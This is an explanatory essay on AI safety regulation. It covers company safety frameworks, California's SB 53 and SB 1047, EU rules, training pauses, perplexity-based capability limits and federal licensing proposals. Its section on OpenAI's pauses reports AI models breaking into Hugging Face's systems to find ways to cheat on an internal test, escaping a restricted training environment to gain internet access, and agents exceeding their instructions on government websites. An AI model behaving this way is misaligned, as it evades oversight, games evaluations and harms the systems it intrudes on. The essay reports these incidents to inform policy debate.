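Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since anyone with bad intentions would already be using the competitor's model. If a third company then lowered its safeguards to match OpenAI's, both could still claim to be more careful than the competitor that started the decline. The argument for such clauses, which Anthropic also made for dropping its pause, is that a careful company gains little safety by restricting itself alone.

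### Laws that make companies keep their word

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights, among other subjects, but the law sets no maximum level of risk. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

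*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise and AI changes quickly, so a legislature that writes detailed rules now may get them wrong, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose information that could support better rules later. The report says California has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

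The EU specifies in more detail what a framework must contain. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing and following a code of practice. The code requires measurable risk levels, for example, whereas a Californian framework can describe its thresholds more loosely. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with sections on qualified testers, adequate resources for testing and independent outside assessors. Signatories send the full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

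| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, penalties from August 2026 |
| Who decides what the framework promises | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | The company, within more detailed requirements |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
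| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. However, the European fines are for breaking the AI Act, and a company may refuse to sign the code and try to show compliance in some other way.

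### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, but that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that some of those safeguards were missing, Fortune (2026) reported.

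The missing safeguards were protections against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report.

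In the framework's table of requirements, the safeguards column for High cyber models lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, which describes the dangers. One danger is that a model with both cyber ability and autonomy could escape the company's monitoring. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to address that danger, so OpenAI's reading is possible. But the Midas Project has the better argument, because OpenAI could easily have put the condition next to the requirement if it wanted the condition to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, had already reflected the ambiguity by saying that High cyber models would "probably" need these safeguards.

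The Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI but not sue it under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The dispute was still unresolved in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly introduced the same safeguards.

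### Why a vague promise is safer for the company

A law that punishes only broken promises gives AI developers a reason to make vague ones. If a developer makes ten precise promises, such as testing its models every three months, and has a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. A developer that promises only "appropriate" testing has almost no chance of clearly breaking its promise, even if it tests much less. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Such a disclosure might now be an admission of a violation, which a company could avoid by never setting a deadline.

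In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI now names this document as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures, says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", and says it "may" ask outside experts for advice. The sentence at issue in the Codex dispute is in the older framework, which OpenAI still uses. OpenAI says the two together describe its practices, so a prosecutor might be able to rely on both, but the newer text would be much harder to violate.

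On the other hand, the laws made OpenAI cover more. The newer framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the older one's threshold was thousands of deaths. It also has risk levels for losing control of a model and a provisional one for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the older framework in 2025. OpenAI also promises to publish a list of important changes, with reasons. The laws may have produced a wider range of weaker promises, though nobody can be sure what OpenAI would have written without them.

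Supporters of these laws reasonably reply to complaints about vague wording that outsiders can scrutinize even a vague document. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report, which it could compare. SaferAI could not have graded 12 frameworks if companies had kept them private. Stelling and colleagues add that once one company makes a specific promise, its competitors cannot easily claim that it is impractical. They cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

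New York City's hiring law shows how publication requirements can fail, since outsiders could not tell which employers should have published an audit. SB 53 should be easier to monitor, because there are only a handful of large AI developers and outsiders would notice a missing framework. But noticing a bad framework doesn't make a company improve it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies seem to break their promises when they conflict with releasing a model. It also argues that companies are now writing the standards they will be judged by, and that these standards are largely inadequate. The group looks for broken promises, so its examples cannot show how often companies keep them.

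### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI did interrupt some of its research for safety in 2026. In July it disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models involved were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then decided case by case which work could resume.

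OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

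OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a new model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Many Astra workloads stayed paused in August, but training and tests that met OpenAI's strictest new security rules continued.

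It is unclear whether this broke the promise. A strict reader could object that some development continued after the warning of 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the result and was already applying stronger security. The clause also ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which it chooses itself. If it wrote them down quickly, it might barely have to stop, although the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching the thresholds.

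The August precautions were insufficient. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which cites OpenAI's incident report, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment on 20 September and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the news became public around 25 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with internet access barred during frontier training. The halt lasted about six days from the announcement, and at most eleven if OpenAI stopped as soon as the model got out.

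Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed a different problem, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that lawmakers and experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

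The pauses are real evidence that a leading developer will accept delays, even in a competitive market and without a court order. But they are weak evidence that one would stop for months because it could not prove a model safe. Both followed embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix systems that its models could break out of. The second pause was also short. The largest run was on hold for longer, which may have been a bigger sacrifice, but only OpenAI knows how much it lost from the delay.

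After training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said on 22 October that they had discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. In November OpenAI started a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can examine things that no published framework would reveal, but they work there at OpenAI's invitation.

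## Proof of safety before an AI model is released

Under SB 53, a developer mainly has to keep its own promises. A stricter rule would bar developers from releasing a new model, or even training it, until someone had shown that it was safe enough. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to prove that new drugs are safe, and reactor operators need a licence from the NRC. But drug makers can run trials that regulators accept as evidence, while AI developers have no agreed way to show that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Such a rule could therefore in practice become a ban.

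### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used, and models of similar ability. Under the first draft, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if, before training began, it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have or come close to having a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a weapon of mass destruction or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin, allow for changes others might later make to the model, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

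Developers could feasibly prove safety for a model weaker than an existing safe one, and the draft let them rely on such comparisons. For a model meant to outperform everything before it, the developer would have had to rule out abilities that nobody could yet test for. A developer that could not do so could still train the model, but had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained.

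By the summer, the bill instead required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a term that covered much the same kinds of disaster as before. Companies complained that nobody knew how much assurance was reasonable. In August Wiener accepted another change that required developers only to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. Courts have long applied this standard in negligence cases.

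Suppose a developer searches its model for dangerous biological knowledge with the best methods available, finds none and releases the model. A year later, somebody invents a way of questioning it that produces instructions for making a virus. Under the February draft, the developer's conclusion would have been wrong, though perhaps excusably so. Under the August version, the developer would probably have complied, because a careful competitor would have done the same. Compliance now depended more on how carefully the developer behaved and less on what the model could do, although the bill still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The August amendments also removed the threat of perjury and mostly limited fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent.

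### Why open-weight developers called it a ban

Some developers, including Meta, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. If a developer had to rule out misuse even after such changes, it would have to show that the model lacked dangerous knowledge, because it could not rely on safeguards inside the model.

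The shutdown duty alarmed these developers too. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies from thousands of other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might later delete. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, objected to regulating a general-purpose technology at all. He compared AI to an electric motor, whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will be used in a blender rather than a guided bomb.

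Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that the bill affected very few developers. Later drafts covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold. Wiener also limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, and made the original developer no longer responsible for versions on which someone else had spent more than $10 million. The final bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

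These changes answered most of the objection about shutdown but less of the one about modification, because the original developer was still responsible for a model that someone else had modified for $200. An open model without dangerous abilities could have passed, but one that could really help somebody build a biological weapon would almost certainly have failed the February criterion and probably the August one. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on whether anyone should publish such a model.

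The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in risky settings. He said it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that the standard was impossible to meet, and because of the veto, nobody found out whether developers could have met any of the three criteria. States have since turned to disclosure laws such as SB 53.

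### The argument for a standard nobody can meet yet

Some people accept that no developer could prove the most advanced AI safe today, and conclude that developers should stop. A carmaker can learn from a crash and recall its cars, but if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The developer chooses to create the risk, earns the profits and knows most about the system, while most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. If the evidence is inconclusive, which it often will be, the model goes on sale if the government must prove it dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it safe.

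Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested by analogy with nuclear power that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. With eight billion people alive, that would still come to an average of 80 deaths a year, compared with 80 million for a 1% chance. Russell has also proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or break into other computers. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems would not cross them. When companies say they don't know how to prove this, he replies that they should not release the systems until they do.

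Testing could not show that an AI system meets Russell's extinction limit of one in 100 million per year, because by the 3/n rule that would take about 300 million years without an extinction. A developer would need an argument based on how the system works, similar to the calculations engineers use for rare failures in aircraft. But those engineers start from measured failure rates, and nobody has comparable data for an AI system turning against its operators.

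In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies should estimate the risk that remains after their precautions, including the chances of overlooking a dangerous ability, failing to detect it and failing to control it. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under current conditions, but the three spoke only for themselves. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, in versions no later than March 2025, and found that none described how to estimate the remaining risk. Tests alone cannot supply that estimate, because a model may be capable of more than a test shows. Like SaferAI's grading of 12 frameworks, their review also found little about unforeseen dangers or acceptable levels of risk.

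Suppose a developer guesses that a new model has a 10% chance of possessing an ability that could cause extinction, that tests would miss this ability 20% of the time, and that one undetected case in ten would end in extinction within a year. The total risk is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2%,

which is 200,000 times Russell's limit. If each of the three guesses were ten times too high, the risk would still be 200 times the limit.

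Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to look this bad, and suspect that companies avoid publishing them for that reason. They know that critics would dispute any number a company gave, but consider this an advantage because it would expose the company's assumptions. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for using them to decide who gets a licence, because a developer could change the result a thousandfold by adjusting guesses that nobody can check. Even the NRC, with much better data, decided against using estimates this way in 1990.

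The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories include Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no numerical threshold for safety. Developers could contribute evidence towards a scientific consensus, but public buy-in is a political condition that a developer might fail to meet even with a perfectly safe system.

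### Undefined tests, competitors and lost benefits

It is unclear how anyone would tell whether the Statement's conditions had been met. If 80% of specialists thought a system safe and 20% expected it to kill everyone, some people would call that a broad consensus and others would be horrified. Other campaigners have been similarly vague. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, but they did not say how safe a model should have to be. Criteria this vague give engineers little to work towards, as Anthropic found with ASL-4. Supporters can reply that nobody will be able to write a better test until researchers understand these systems, and that this ignorance does not justify building them in the meantime.

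A national rule may also let foreign developers take the lead. If the nearest foreign competitor is six months behind, stopping every domestic company delays the most dangerous systems by about six months, unless the competitor stops too. A law can cover foreign companies that sell models in the country, but it cannot easily cover a model that a company abroad uses only for its own research. Restricting the supply of advanced chips could lengthen the delay, and an international agreement could remove much of the problem, though someone would have to verify compliance.

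A delay would also mean more deaths if AI would speed up medicine. Suppose advanced AI would save a million people a year. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If a year of safety research would cut that chance from 10% to 9%, the delay would be well worth it, because it would save 80 million lives on average. But someone who puts the entire risk at 1 in 100,000 should reject the delay, since even removing the risk completely would save only 80,000. Whether to accept a delay therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the systems are and how much a delay would help, especially if competitors carried on. A rule that covered only the most capable systems would lose fewer benefits, since people could keep using the AI they already had.

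### When to call it a moratorium

A licensing rule requires evidence that an applicant could plausibly produce. If the people proposing a rule cannot describe any evidence that would be sufficient, or know that no developer will have it for years, the rule is a moratorium of unknown length, though that does not make it a bad idea. Russell's description of the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, is therefore hard to accept.

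If lawmakers openly called the requirement a moratorium, they would have to decide whether it stops only public release or also training and use inside the company, who could end it, and when they would review it. If they wrote it as a supposedly ordinary safety test instead, officials would face those questions later, under pressure to find some way for a popular product to pass, as the FDA did with the Delaney clause. Supporters have a reason to avoid the word "moratorium", because fewer politicians will vote for one than for a safety test.

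Many people in Washington and San Francisco now prefer to talk about "pacing" AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes this from a pause and defines it as choosing how fast development proceeds and slowing it when institutions can't keep up. Leicht adds that nobody knows how it would work in practice.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where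 the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, for which OpenAI's chief scientist had argued eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the piece that really came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on for N pieces. Then

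loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

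Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

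| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

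A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov analysed 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A cap might therefore cut the pace of progress to about 52% of what it would be without one (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect and doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies, which would have more reason to invest in everything else if pretraining were capped.

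This also worries Kaplan, because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Companies could also deliberately make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its abilities. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else. Even honest companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different data.

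Kaplan would add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check them.

Most of this debate is about when a limit should apply, but developers also need to know what they must show to get past one. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan's test of whether a model can evade monitors could become a criterion, but somebody would have to decide how often a model may evade them and still pass. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, so any such criterion may become harder to meet over time.

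Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule that requires no proof. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. An auditor can easily check a waiting period, but waiting makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to find and fix problems.

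### Two models withdrawn without a published criterion

The US government has already blocked models without waiting for an agreed test. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

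The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a model off the market, even one from a leading American company. Other developers cannot learn from it how to avoid a withdrawal, because the government has not published a criterion that models must meet. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy may be necessary if a model has revealed a dangerous weakness in important software. But without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike, and companies that want to comply have to guess what officials will accept.

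### What a model would have to pass under the federal proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three ways to give such decisions a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that under each proposal, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The table compares the three proposals with OpenAI's proposal and with a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October.

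| Proposal | When a model may proceed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | When the developer shows enough safeguards for the next threshold | Not stated |
| MONITOR Act | When the government approves its release | The new regulator, using independent testers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Unless the government blocks it as dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | The new regulator, using independent testers |
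| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | When it meets government safety standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | The Commerce Department, using government testers |
| Anthropic's draft | Unless it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk above a stated size | The government, using independent testers |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most straightforward licensing bill of the three. Developers would need approval before releasing a model, but the criteria for approval would depend on the regulator's evaluations. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

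The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill about audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding safety standards. A developer could therefore follow every procedure and still not know whether its model was acceptable.

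The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and minimum levels of human oversight. These powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Representative Sara Jacobs said that the emergency power was for models posing "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

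All three proposals let officials set the acceptable level of risk. This is normal for technical rules, and Congress would probably choose a worse number than specialists would. But it means nobody can yet say how strict the laws would be. Under the SAFE AI Act, one Commerce Secretary could approve nearly every model and the next could impose something close to a moratorium. In September, Senate negotiators were considering another open-ended criterion, a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The proposal resembles the last version of SB 1047, but would also let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

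Anthropic's draft is much more specific, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

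The draft would put the burden of proof on the government, so its numbers are less strict than they look. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 5% chance of helping somebody kill a million people within the next five years. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths, a thousand times the figure in the draft, but the company could argue that the danger was not imminent. If the evaluators could not tell whether the model was dangerous, it would go on sale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.
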